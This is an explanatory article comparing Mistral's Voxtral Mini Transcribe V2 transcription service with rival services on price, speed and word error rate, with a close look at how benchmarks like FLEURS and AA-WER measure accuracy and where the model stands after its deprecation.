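# Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2: its price, accuracy and speed compared with rival transcription services

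## What Mistral released and what it claimed

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 is an AI model that converts recorded speech to text. The French AI company Mistral released it on 4 February 2026 as a paid service, at $0.003 per minute of audio, or 18 cents an hour. Mistral claimed that it offered the lowest error rate at the lowest price and ran about three times faster than a leading rival. Nearly nine months later Mistral deprecated it in favour of a successor, although customers can probably still use it.

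Mistral calls the model both "Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2" and "Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2", sometimes on the same page. In code, its name is voxtral-mini-2602, where the digits give the year and month of release.

The announcement, Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026), introduced two models at once. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 does batch transcription, in which a user submits a finished recording and gets the transcript back in one reply. Its sibling, Voxtral Realtime, does streaming transcription, in which text appears while someone is still speaking. ("Batch" has a second meaning at Mistral, which also sells a Batch feature for processing many files together. That is a separate thing.)

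Realtime costs $0.006 per minute, twice the price of the batch model. Users can set how long it waits before committing to a word, down to less than 200 milliseconds. Mistral reported that Realtime matches the batch model's accuracy at a delay of 2.4 seconds, and that its word error rate stays within 1 to 2% of the batch model's at 480 milliseconds.

The two models also differ in who can run them. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Mistral published Realtime's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, but did not publish the batch model's. The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition at $0.003 per minute* reports that customers could use the batch model only through Mistral's chat assistant Le Chat, a test page in the developer console, and the API (the interface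 through which other programs call the service). Mistral's *Voxtral* collection on the hosting site Hugging Face is consistent with this, as its downloadable models include Realtime and two models from 2025 but not the batch model. But Mistral also offered both models for "on-premise or private cloud setups", so a large customer could presumably arrange to run the batch model privately.

Because the weights are closed, everybody else can use the model only as a service on Mistral's servers. Outsiders' speed measurements therefore include the effects of those servers and the network as well as the model, and outsiders will have no copy of the model when Mistral switches it off.

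### What the batch model can do

The model transcribes 13 languages: English, French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It accepts recordings of up to three hours in a single request, and a three-hour recording costs 54 cents at the list price. The new version does more than Mistral's first Voxtral models but also costs more than they did in July 2025, when prices started at $0.001 a minute.

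One addition was diarization, which labels who said what in a recording. Mistral noted that when two people talk at once, the model typically transcribes only one of them. A transcript of a meeting where people interrupt each other will therefore be missing some of what they said.

Mistral also added context biasing. A user can send up to 100 words or phrases with the recording to steer the model towards the right spelling of names and technical terms. Mistral tuned the feature for English and called its support for other languages experimental.

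The model can also attach a start and end time to every word, which subtitling software needs. It detects the language of a recording by itself, but Mistral's *Offline Transcription* guide recommends naming the language in the request, if the user knows it, for better accuracy. According to the guide as of August 2026, a request could not both name the language and ask for timestamps, a restriction the announcement left out. Someone making Dutch subtitles therefore had to let the model detect the language.

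Mistral listed noise robustness as a feature too, mentioning factory floors and busy call centres, but put no number on it.

### What a user sends and gets back

On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison published an example API request in his blog post *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*, which reuses Mistral's title. The request has five fields besides the secret key that identifies the paying customer.

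| Field | Value in Willison's example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| model | voxtral-mini-latest | Selects the model, here through an alias for the current version |
| file | Pelican talk at the library.m4a | Supplies the recording |
| diarize | true | Turns on speaker labels |
| context_bias | Datasette | Steers the spelling of this word, the name of Willison's own data software |
| timestamp_granularities | segment | Gives each stretch of speech a start and end time ("word" would do so for each word) |

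The service returns structured text that another program can read. The sample in Mistral's *Audio Transcriptions Endpoints* reference contains the model's name, the full transcript, a code for the detected language, a list of timed segments (empty here) and the length of the audio processed (203 seconds). Mistral made that sample with the 2025 model. At the V2 price, transcribing the same recording would cost about one cent.

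With timestamps switched on, the model splits the transcript into short timed segments. Willison ran the pelican recording through the test page in Mistral's console, and his screenshot shows a start time, an end time, a speaker icon and a few words on each line. The line from 6:41 to 6:43 reads "Pacifica, you can find them there." The model kept the speaker's false starts, such as "they will sit right, they'll fly north". Willison called the test page excellent, mostly for its interface. He praised the accuracy of Realtime, which had handled fast speech full of programming jargon in a live demo, but that is little evidence of the batch model's accuracy.

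### Word error rate

To say that one transcription service is more accurate than another, somebody has to count mistakes. The usual measure is word error rate, or WER. A tester takes a recording for which a correct transcript exists, runs it through the service, and lines the two texts up word by word so that they differ in as few places as possible. Then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (words the service left out), I the number of insertions (words it added) and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

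Suppose the speaker said:

> ten pelicans fly north along the bluffs every single morning

and the service returned:

> ten pelicans flew north along bluffs every single good morning

The service wrote "flew" for "fly" (one substitution), dropped "the" (one deletion) and added "good" (one insertion). The correct transcript has ten words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A lower WER is better. Insertions count as errors but do not add to the word count of the correct transcript, so a service that adds enough words can score above 100%.

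WER counts every error equally, so dropping "the" raises it as much as inserting "good" or getting a patient's name or a drug dose wrong. Mistral advertised a WER of 4%, which means one error in every 25 words, or about 20 on a 500-word page. How much those errors matter depends on which words they affect.

### The argument for "best price-performance"

Mistral concluded that the new model "offers the best price-performance of any transcription API". The announcement ran the supporting claims together in two sentences, and they are easier to test apart:

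1. The model's word error rate is about 4% on FLEURS, a public test set of people reading sentences aloud in many languages. The figure is an average over what Mistral called the top ten languages.
2. It is more accurate than four named rivals: GPT-4o mini Transcribe, the smaller of two transcription models that OpenAI introduced in 2025; Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts audio among other inputs; Universal, from the American speech-recognition company AssemblyAI; and Nova, from Deepgram, another American speech company.
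3. It matches the quality of Scribe v2, the transcription model of ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices.
4. It costs one-fifth as much as Scribe v2. At $0.003 per minute, this puts Scribe v2 at about $0.015.
5. It processes audio about three times faster than Scribe v2.

If all of this is true, Voxtral's transcripts are as good as Scribe v2's, and it is much cheaper and also faster. Choosing between the two would then involve no trade-off between price, accuracy and speed.

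Mistral's sentence about the other four rivals covers accuracy but not price, which appears only in a chart that plots each service's error rate against its cost. A more accurate service is the better buy if it costs the same or less. If a rival is less accurate but cheaper, the answer depends on how much errors matter to the buyer. For example, a hypothetical service with a 5% error rate at $0.002 per minute would make about 450 errors in an hour of ordinary speech, which has roughly 9,000 words, and would charge 12 cents. A service with Mistral's advertised figures would make about 360 errors and charge 18 cents. A company that pays people to correct transcripts would spend the extra six cents to avoid 90 errors, but a company that only wants to search a large archive of old calls might not. "Best price-performance" therefore means different things to these two buyers, and Mistral did not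 give a formula for it.

The word "any" is also too strong. The five named rivals are a fair sample of the market but not all of it, and one cheaper service with equal accuracy would make the conclusion false.

Mistral presented speed as a separate selling point, not as part of its main argument. In the announcement, it compared the model's speed only with that of Scribe v2, and did not claim to be faster than OpenAI, Google, AssemblyAI or Deepgram.

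Elsewhere in the same announcement, Mistral made the stronger claim that the model had "the lowest word error rate, at the lowest price point". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about Scribe v2, because if the two models match on quality, the new one can at best tie for the lowest error rate. The more modest claim, that the model ties on accuracy at a much lower price, is probably a fairer account of what Mistral believed it had shown.

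Mistral also published a chart plotting average diarization error rates against price, using five English benchmarks and one multilingual one. Diarization error measures how much speech time a system misses, falsely detects or assigns to the wrong speaker. Mistral also wrote that the model's performance in languages other than English "significantly outpaces competitors".

All these comparisons came from Mistral, which sells the model. The Decoder's report on the release attributed the accuracy ranking to Mistral and added no test of its own. Early coverage that repeated the ranking is therefore not independent evidence for it.

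### Deprecation

Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026), now lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026 and names Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 as the replacement. The new model is part of a family Mistral released on 20 October and costs slightly more, at $0.0035 per minute according to Mistral's *Voxtral 3* announcement.

Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays accessible until its retirement date, after which requests fail with a "404" error. So the old model should still have worked in early December 2026. In late November, Mistral's *Voice* guide offered migration instructions to developers whose code "still calls Voxtral 2 models", which makes most sense if such code still runs but doesn't prove that it does. Mistral's *Models Overview* doesn't settle the matter, because it lists voxtral-mini-2602 under a heading that covers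 both deprecated and retired models.

Neither the model's page nor Mistral's *Changelog*, whose entries run to 22 October, gives a switch-off date. The lifecycle policy sets a six-month notice period for models in General Availability, Mistral's term for finished products as opposed to previews. Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 was almost certainly in General Availability, because Mistral reserves aliases ending in "-latest" for such models, and in August 2026 the alias voxtral-mini-latest pointed to it. Six months from 31 October would be the end of April 2027.

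That date is a best guess, and Mistral has given less notice before. According to ChangeRadar's *Mistral* page, which tracks changes to AI services, the company deprecated the original Voxtral Mini on 27 February 2026 and set its retirement for 31 May, about three months later. The six-month rule may be newer than that. Mistral announced on 29 September 2026 that it was deprecating OCR 4.0, a model that reads scanned documents, and would retire it the next day, though customers could move to version 4.1 at the same price. A business that depends on the old Voxtral model would be unwise to count on having it until April.

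Willison's example request uses a "-latest" alias, which can move to a newer version once that version reaches General Availability. Mistral warns that both behaviour and price may change when the alias moves. The successor to this model came out as a preview, so on release it was not yet eligible to take over a "-latest" name. Writing voxtral-mini-2602 in the model field ensures that the request goes to this model for as long as it remains available.

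## What the 4% word error rate measures

Mistral's 4% word error rate is an average over short sentences that people read aloud. It very probably covers only ten of the model's 13 languages, leaving out the three with the highest error rates. Mistral's own average over all 13 is 5.90%, and the model's word error rate on one set of English phone calls is 12.74%.

### What people read in FLEURS

FLEURS is a set of recordings in 102 languages. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built it from 2,009 English Wikipedia sentences that human translators had already put into 101 other languages. The team sought three native speakers to read each sentence aloud in each language. Other workers checked every recording against the text and threw out those that did not match, which left between zero and three recordings per sentence. In the first version, about a fifth of the sentences had none. The team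 kept any background noise. No recording is longer than 30 seconds.

This produced roughly 12 hours of speech per language, most of it meant for training models. The test portion uses 350 of the sentences and averages just under three hours of speech per language. That is about 17,700 words for a Western European language, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two services is about 18 words. Several of those 18 could be the same word, because up to three people read each sentence and a model can get a difficult name wrong each time.

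Anyone can download FLEURS, including the training portion. A model trained on those recordings would be better prepared for the test than for a customer's audio, and readers can't tell from a good score whether this happened.

Speech read aloud is also easier to transcribe. A reader speaks one complete sentence without searching for words, and nobody talks over them. The correct transcript is also known, because it existed before anyone spoke. On a phone call, people abandon sentences halfway and interrupt each other, and a traditional phone line cuts off the high frequencies that help a listener tell "s" from "f". Whoever writes the reference transcript has to decide what the speakers said, and may get it wrong.

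### Scores by language

The announcement gave a single number for accuracy. *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Mistral's streaming model, compares it with the batch model and reports the batch model's error rate in every language on two test sets, FLEURS and Common Voice. Common Voice is a large collection of sentences that volunteers recorded.

| Language | FLEURS (%) | Common Voice (%) |
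| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 2.17 | 4.15 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 3.93 |
| English | 3.32 | 8.61 |
| German | 3.54 | 4.35 |
| Portuguese | 3.56 | 6.58 |
| Japanese (characters) | 4.14 | 12.87 |
| French | 4.32 | 7.21 |
| Russian | 4.75 | 5.18 |
| Dutch | 4.78 | 4.38 |
| Chinese (characters) | 7.30 | 9.04 |
| Hindi | 10.33 | 10.26 |
| Korean | 12.29 | 20.29 |
| Arabic | 13.54 | 46.06 |
| Average | 5.90 | 8.07 (without Arabic) |

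The averages count every language equally. The 5.90% for FLEURS is clearly not "approximately 4%", but the chart in the announcement covered only "the top-10 languages", which Mistral did not list. Leaving out Arabic, Korean and Hindi gives

(2.17 + 2.63 + 3.32 + 3.54 + 3.56 + 4.14 + 4.32 + 4.75 + 4.78 + 7.30) / 10 = 4.05

which fits the claim well. There are 286 ways to pick ten languages out of 13, and only one other choice gives an average that rounds to 4%. That is the same set with Hindi in place of Chinese, at 4.35%.

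The "top ten" are most likely the languages in which the model makes the fewest errors, rather than the most widely spoken ones. The first ten languages in Mistral's list, which appears to run roughly from most to least spoken, include Arabic, Hindi and Chinese and average 5.74%, too high to match the 4% figure. This is an inference from the scores, and Mistral may have used slightly different scoring rules for the chart.

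If it is right, the 4% is an accurate average of a favourable selection. A customer could expect an error rate below 4% on similar material in Italian or Spanish, but should expect more than 12% on Arabic recordings.

### Words and characters

For two languages in the table, Chinese and Japanese, Liu and colleagues reported character error rate (CER) instead of WER. CER uses the same formula but counts wrong, missing and added characters instead of words. Both languages are normally written without spaces between words, so a tester would have to decide where each word ends before counting them.

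CER is usually lower than WER for the same transcript. If a service writes "pelican" for "pelicans", the whole word counts as an error in WER, but only one of its eight characters does in CER. The gap depends on the language and the errors. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a speech recogniser not adapted to Garrusi Kurdish had a WER of 97.85% and a CER of 51.20% on the same output.

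An average that mixes word and character error rates has no exact meaning. For example, it is not quite true that the model gets one word in 25 wrong across the ten languages, because the Chinese and Japanese scores count characters. Leaving out those two languages lowers the average from 4.05% to 3.63%. Across all the languages with a true WER, the average is 5.93%, almost the same as the 5.90% for all 13. But splitting the Chinese and Japanese texts into words and scoring those would probably raise both languages' error rates, and therefore the averages.

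Korean is a borderline case because it is written with spaces between words, but Conneau and colleagues warn that transcribers may use them irregularly. A service can therefore recognize every word correctly and still be marked wrong for putting a space in a different place from the reference. Some of the model's 12.29% word error rate in Korean may come from this. When Mistral published FLEURS results for the successor models in October 2026, it scored Korean and Thai in characters too. That is reasonable, but it means the February and October averages are not comparable. The October average also includes more languages.

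### Harder recordings

Liu and colleagues also tested the batch model on ten sets of short English recordings, where its average WER was 7.27%.

| Test set | Material | WER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks, easier recordings | 1.60 |
| SPGISpeech | Companies' earnings calls | 1.74 |
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks, harder recordings | 3.24 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3.50 |
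| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 6.81 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts and online video | 10.39 |
| CHiME-4 | Sentences read aloud in noisy places | 10.42 |
| Earnings-22 | Earnings calls with a wide range of accents | 10.67 |
| Switchboard | Phone conversations between strangers | 11.54 |
| CallHome | Phone calls, mostly to family and friends | 12.74 |

The model makes eight times as many errors per word on CallHome as on the easier audiobooks. The two sets of phone conversations have the highest error rates in the table, which matters because Mistral suggested call centres as a use for the model. The announcement advertised noise robustness without giving a figure, and the closest measure of it is the error rate on CHiME-4. People in that set read prepared sentences, as in FLEURS, but in places like buses and cafés, and the model gets about one word in ten wrong.

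Error rates can differ widely even for the same type of recording. SPGISpeech and Earnings-22 both consist of earnings calls, yet the error rate on one is six times that on the other. Accents probably account for part of the gap, and differences in how the transcribers worked may account for more. A service that leaves out every "um" and false start will score well against a human transcript that also omits them, but badly against one that includes them.

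On longer English recordings, the word error rate averaged 7.11%. It was 2.86% on full TED talks, 4.08% on clips from a late-night television show, and 9.81% and 11.69% on two sets of earnings calls. The researchers cut the hour-long calls into ten-minute pieces, so the results give little indication of accuracy near the end of a three-hour recording, the maximum length the service accepts.

Results on Common Voice suggest that FLEURS is easy even by the standards of read speech. On the ten languages that the 4% figure probably covers, the model averages 6.63% on Common Voice against 4.05% on FLEURS. The English rate more than doubles on Common Voice, though the Dutch and Hindi rates are slightly lower. Liu and colleagues left Arabic out of their Common Voice average because every model they tested had an error rate above 45% on it. Including Arabic raises the batch model's average from 8.07%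 to 10.99%.

None of these sets contains meetings where several people talk across a room. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares seven systems, none of them from Mistral, on recordings with several speakers. The lowest error rate under the cleanest conditions was 30%, and two of the systems went above 80% on the hardest set. The scoring may account for part of these error rates, since there is no single correct word order when two people talk at once. Still, the 4% figure is not a reliable guide for a buyer who wants transcripts of meetings.

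### Text normalisation

Before counting errors, a tester has to decide what counts as a difference. Suppose the reference transcript is

> the doctor ordered twenty-five tests on monday

and the service returns

> The doctor ordered 25 tests on Monday.

Even if a transcription service hears every word correctly, its word error rate depends on how much the tester rewrites the service's transcript and the reference transcript into a common form before comparing them. This rewriting is called text normalisation.

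| What the tester does first | Errors | Words in reference | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 ("The", "25", "Monday.") | 7 | 43% |
| Removes capitals and punctuation | 2 ("25" for "twenty five") | 8 | 25% |
| Also turns number words into digits | 0 | 7 | 0% |

In the second row, removing the hyphen splits "twenty-five" in two, so "25" counts as one substituted word and one missing word.

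Many testers use the normalisation code that OpenAI published with Whisper, its freely downloadable speech recogniser. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, point out that this code converts numbers only in English. For other languages it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation. Even in English, it turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", so a perfect transcript can get a WER of 66%.

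To measure how much the way numbers are written affects WER, Kacprzak and Fraś took speeches from the Polish parliament and compared two transcripts of each, one with the numbers in words and the other with digits. The WER between the two was 2.17%, although both were correct. It fell to zero once the researchers ran both through a number normaliser they had written for Polish. For English speeches in the European Parliament, the same comparison gave 0.98% before normalisation and 0.31% after.

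Normalisation can also change which system has the lower error rate. The researchers ran Whisper on the English speeches twice, the second time with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. When the reference also had numbers in words, the error rate was slightly lower with the prompt (8.38%) than without it (8.46%). After the researchers normalised the numbers on both sides, it was clearly higher with the prompt (8.36%) than without it (7.87%). The prompt had made the transcripts less accurate, but the first comparison hid this because the prompt had also made their number format more like the reference's.

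Different alphabets cause much larger distortions. In the Kurdish study, the recogniser's output was in Arabic script and the reference was in Latin letters, so at first no words matched and the WER was 111.70%. Converting the output to Latin letters lowered it to 102.36%, and simplifying the spelling lowered it to the final 97.85%. The speech recognition was equally poor in all three cases. A milder spelling mismatch might explain the Arabic results on Common Voice, which are unusual given that the same Mistral model has a 13.54% error rate on Arabic in FLEURS, but this is only a guess.

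Liu and colleagues do not describe how they normalised text for scoring, so every figure in the table of languages is somewhat uncertain, particularly outside English. Kacprzak and Fraś found that normalisation changed scores on the European Parliament speeches by up to about one percentage point, which would be a large change for a model with a 2.63% error rate in Spanish. They also cite earlier research in which normalisation made scores for Indian scripts look better than they should, so the Hindi result needs the same caution.

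On 1 December 2026, Mistral released its multilingual normaliser as open source in a technical post about the successor models, *Voxtral Transcribe 3*. Anyone can now apply Mistral's rules to the output of any service. While the old model is still available, an outsider could run it on FLEURS, apply the normaliser, and compare the results with the published ones. A small discrepancy wouldn't prove much, because Mistral may have changed the rules since February as it expanded from 13 languages to 53.

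### Names, numbers and invented text

Names make up a small share of most speech, so a service can get many of them wrong and still have a low WER. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) measured this for streaming dictation in English, using messages that mentioned people, products and apps. Of the 10,776 words, 183 were names. Deepgram's service had the largest gap: it got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its overall WER. Five more systems had gaps of about five to six points, though the statistical evidence for these was weaker. Much of the gap came from whispered messages and messages with a fan running in the background. In quiet recordings, no system was clearly worse at names than at other words.

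This also means a FLEURS score is a poor guide to whether Voxtral's context biasing works. A law firm that supplies its clients' names with each recording could get much more useful transcripts even if the WER barely changed.

How much a number affects the word error rate depends on how the tester normalises it. Written as digits, the year 1984 is one word, and a service that transcribes it as 1994 makes one error. Written out in French, it is six words, and the service would get most of them right. A wrong year therefore adds about the same number of errors either way, but the total number of words changes, which changes the percentage.

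An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across recordings. Suppose a test has 100 recordings of 20 words each. A WER of 4% means 80 errors, which could be one small error in each of 80 recordings, or four transcripts with every word wrong and 96 perfect ones. The second pattern would be more dangerous if the four bad transcripts read like normal sentences.

That can happen because speech models that generate text one piece at a time, as chatbots do, sometimes produce fluent passages that nobody spoke. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports a WER of 229.3% for one version of the model on the Amharic part of FLEURS. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so that version must have added at least 1.29 words for every word in the correct transcript.

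Amharic is not among Voxtral's languages, and recognisers have improved a great deal since 2022. Occasional invented text would be harder to detect with FLEURS, because every clip is short and contains a sentence that a human has checked. Long silences and hold music, both common in call-centre recordings, are more likely to cause it. Mistral's published error rates do not count invented passages separately, so a customer with such audio would have to check a sample of its own transcripts for them.

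## Whether it was more accurate than the rivals Mistral named

In the broadest independent test of the model, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 made fewer errors than four of the five rivals Mistral named, though its lead over AssemblyAI's Universal is too small to mean much. The fifth, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, made about 40% fewer errors than Voxtral. The test covers only English. Nearly all the evidence for other languages comes from Mistral, and it is more favourable to the model.

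### Mistral's evidence

In its announcement, Mistral supported the ranking with a chart of average error rates on FLEURS. The *Voxtral Realtime* paper has more detail, but only for one of the five rivals, GPT-4o mini Transcribe. It also covers Scribe v2 Realtime, an ElevenLabs model that the announcement did not name.

| Average error rate (%) | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Scribe v2 Realtime |
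| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLEURS, 13 languages | 5.90 | 7.95 | 8.34 |
| Common Voice, 12 languages | 8.07 | 12.85 | 20.85 |
| Short English recordings | 7.27 | 7.93 | 7.33 |
| Longer English recordings | 7.11 | 7.97 | 7.43 |

Mistral's model beats OpenAI's on all four averages. It also wins in 12 of the 13 languages on FLEURS, which is stronger evidence than any single gap between them. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win 12 or more languages by chance less than once in 250 tries.

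The exception is Hindi, where Mistral's model has an error rate of 10.33% and OpenAI's has 8.39%. On Common Voice, however, Mistral's Hindi error rate is 10.26% and OpenAI's is 23.90%, so neither model is clearly better at Hindi. In English, OpenAI's model has a lower error rate than Mistral's on the Switchboard phone calls (11.15% to 11.54%) and, narrowly, on speeches in the European Parliament (6.79% to 6.81%).

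Chinese, Korean and Japanese account for about four-fifths of Mistral's lead on FLEURS. Over the other ten languages, the lead averages only 0.6 percentage points. The Chinese result looks odd because GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 15.43%, while OpenAI's older Whisper had one of 7.94%. Some of that difference may come from how the newer model writes numbers rather than from misheard speech.

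The paper doesn't test the claim about Scribe v2, because it compares against Scribe v2 Realtime, a streaming model that has to output words before it receives the rest of the recording. In a June 2026 test of streaming services, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI services, measured an English error rate of 3.6% for Scribe v2 Realtime. The firm puts the batch model, Scribe v2, at 2.2%. Mistral found a rough tie with the streaming model in English, which is some evidence against a tie with the batch model.

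The paper gives no figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Universal or Nova. Mistral had already reported wins over two of the four rivals in July 2025, when it said its first Voxtral Mini Transcribe beat GPT-4o mini Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every group of tests.

### The Artificial Analysis test

Artificial Analysis uses each company's service directly, as a customer would, and computes an English word error rate index called AA-WER. Its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes about eight hours of audio in three sets.

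| Set | Material | Recordings | Minutes | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-AgentTalk | People reading out things they might say to a voice assistant or call centre | 469 | about 250 | 50% |
| VoxPopuli, corrected | European Parliament speeches | 628 | about 119 | 25% |
| Earnings-22, corrected | Companies' earnings calls | 6 | about 115 | 25% |

The firm wrote AA-AgentTalk itself and keeps it private. Participants from 17 accent groups recorded the prompts on their own phones and computers. About 30% of the recordings have background noise, and for some, participants were told to speak quickly, quietly or as if tired. Participants corrected the transcripts where they had strayed from the script, and the firm's staff then checked every transcript.

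AA-AgentTalk is a useful second check on Mistral's figures because its recordings are private, so developers can't train on them as they can on FLEURS. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), from the voice company Hume AI, examined 11 speech recognisers for signs that they had been trained on public tests. In one check, the researchers silenced a name or number in a public recording and looked at whether the model wrote it anyway. In another, they looked at whether the model repeated known mistakes in the official transcript. Most of the 11 failed at least one of four such checks.

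The other two sets are public, but Artificial Analysis corrected their transcripts. One official transcript from the European Parliament had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a service that transcribed the phrase correctly would have been marked wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the corrections lowered error rates by an average of 3.5 points on the parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Both changes are larger than the gap between any two of the rivals here. Mistral's paper probably used the uncorrected transcripts, in which case its model's narrow loss on parliamentary speeches is not evidence that the model was less accurate.

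This design dates from 18 February 2026, two weeks after Mistral's release. The previous version, used from September 2025, had about six hours of audio, all of it public, including a set of meetings that the firm dropped because their transcripts had too many errors to fix. Updates in April and May 2026 changed the text normalisation but not the recordings, and the scores of several models fell by one or two tenths of a point.

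Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* showed these scores on 24 November 2026:

| Model | AA-WER (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 3.6 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2 |

Mistral wrote "Deepgram Nova" without a version number, but which version it meant makes no difference. The older Nova-2 scores 5.1% on the servers of Telnyx, a communications company that resells it.

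So in an independent English test, Mistral's model had all four of the wins Mistral claimed, but it did not tie with Scribe v2. At these rates, Mistral's model would make roughly 320 errors in an hour of ordinary speech, and Scribe v2 would make roughly 200. Scribe v2 led the index from the start. In February it had the lowest error rate on two of the three sets and came within a tenth of a percentage point of the lowest on the third. Its predecessor, Scribe v1, also did well, with an error rate of 3.2% according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

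Harder audio might widen the gap. The AA-WER recordings are mostly clear, and half the index is people reading aloud. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, the study of recordings with several speakers, found Scribe v2 and Nova-3 about a point apart under clean conditions. But on CHiME-6, a set of recordings of dinner parties in people's homes, Scribe v2 had an error rate of 35.0% and Nova-3 had 82.6%. Where Mistral's model would fall between them is unknown.

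### How small a difference means something

Artificial Analysis publishes no margins of error for AA-WER. In eight hours of speech, or about 72,000 words, a gap of 0.2 points between two services would be barely detectable even if each service's errors were scattered at random. Such a gap is harder to detect in practice because errors cluster. One speaker with an unfamiliar accent, or one call full of product names, can cause dozens of errors.

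The earnings calls are a weak part of the index, because there are only six of them and they make up a quarter of it. Mistral's model scores 3.59% and Universal 3.82%, a difference of 0.23 points, or about 160 words on the earnings calls. A service would lose that much by skipping one minute of one call. Mistral's lead over GPT-4o mini Transcribe is equivalent to about four skipped minutes, and Scribe v2's lead over Mistral's model to more than six.

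*InterView-C* (2026), a study of survey interviews, compared several free models on 54 recordings. A model from Alibaba beat the 2025 version of Voxtral Mini by 0.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from 0.0 to 0.8, so the true gap could have been close to zero.

The way a company runs a model can also move its score by more than 0.23 points. Artificial Analysis' *Whisper* page, which has the two-decimal figures, lists the same models on different companies' servers:

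- Voxtral Small, a larger Mistral model from 2025, scores 2.77% on Mistral's servers and 3.45% on those of DeepInfra, a hosting company.
- Nova-3 scores 5.18% from Deepgram and 4.82% from Telnyx.
- Whisper Large v3 ranges from 4.07% to 10.06% across five hosts.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to treat a half-point gap on AA-WER as a real difference and ignore a quarter-point gap. By that standard, Mistral's model loses to Scribe v2, ties with Universal and beats the other three.

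### Medical consultations

Omi Health, which is developing note-taking software for doctors, ran a second independent test of the batch model. Its *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue*, updated in March 2026, uses recordings of five- to ten-minute consultations between British doctors and people playing patients. The company left out two of the 57 consultations because several models produced long stretches of invented text on them. Leaving them out somewhat favors models with that fault.

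| Model | Average WER (%) | Worst consultation (%) | Average without the worst (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.45 | 34.5 | 9.0 |
| Scribe v2 | 9.72 | 64.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe, December 2025 version | 11.18 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 11.64 | 44.5 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe, earlier version | 13.65 | 40.4 | 13.2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every consultation counts equally in the average. It shows how much one bad transcript can affect the results in a test of this size. Without each model's worst consultation, Scribe v2 moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Mistral's model ties with the newer OpenAI one.

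On the consultations, Scribe v2 is again clearly more accurate than Mistral's model. So is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Mistral said its model had beaten and which came 1.5 points behind that model on AA-WER. Parakeet, a small free model from Nvidia that Omi Health ran on a laptop, also did better than Mistral's model on the consultations, scoring 9.35%, but worse on AA-WER, scoring 4.55%.

The reason is unclear. The consultations are unscripted conversations in British English, while most of AA-WER is prepared speech, and some models may be better at conversation. Normalisation could also play a part. Omi Health found that the Whisper normaliser turned "oh" into a zero and treated "yeah" and "yes" as different words. It estimated that these and similar faults had added two to three points to every model's error rate, and it replaced the normaliser. Both tests are valid, but a clinic should give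 more weight to this one, and on this evidence accuracy would not have been a reason to choose Mistral over Google.

Mistral's model beats the earlier version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe by two points and roughly ties with the December 2025 update, which was on sale when Mistral made its claim. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the version Mistral tested. Omi Health did not include AssemblyAI or Deepgram.

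There is much less evidence on phone calls. On the day of the release, a user in Hacker News' *Voxtral Transcribe 2* discussion reported that Mistral's technology was at least as good as Nova-3, and much better than AssemblyAI and ElevenLabs, on about 100 calls with strong British accents. The user gave no numbers, however, and was testing streaming, which means the comparison almost certainly concerns Voxtral Realtime and not the batch model.

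### The models Mistral left out

Three of the five companies sold a more accurate model than the one Mistral chose for its comparison.

| Company | Model Mistral named | AA-WER (%) | More accurate model | AA-WER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5 | GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.9 (February) |
| AssemblyAI | Universal | 3.8 | Universal-3 Pro | 3.1 |

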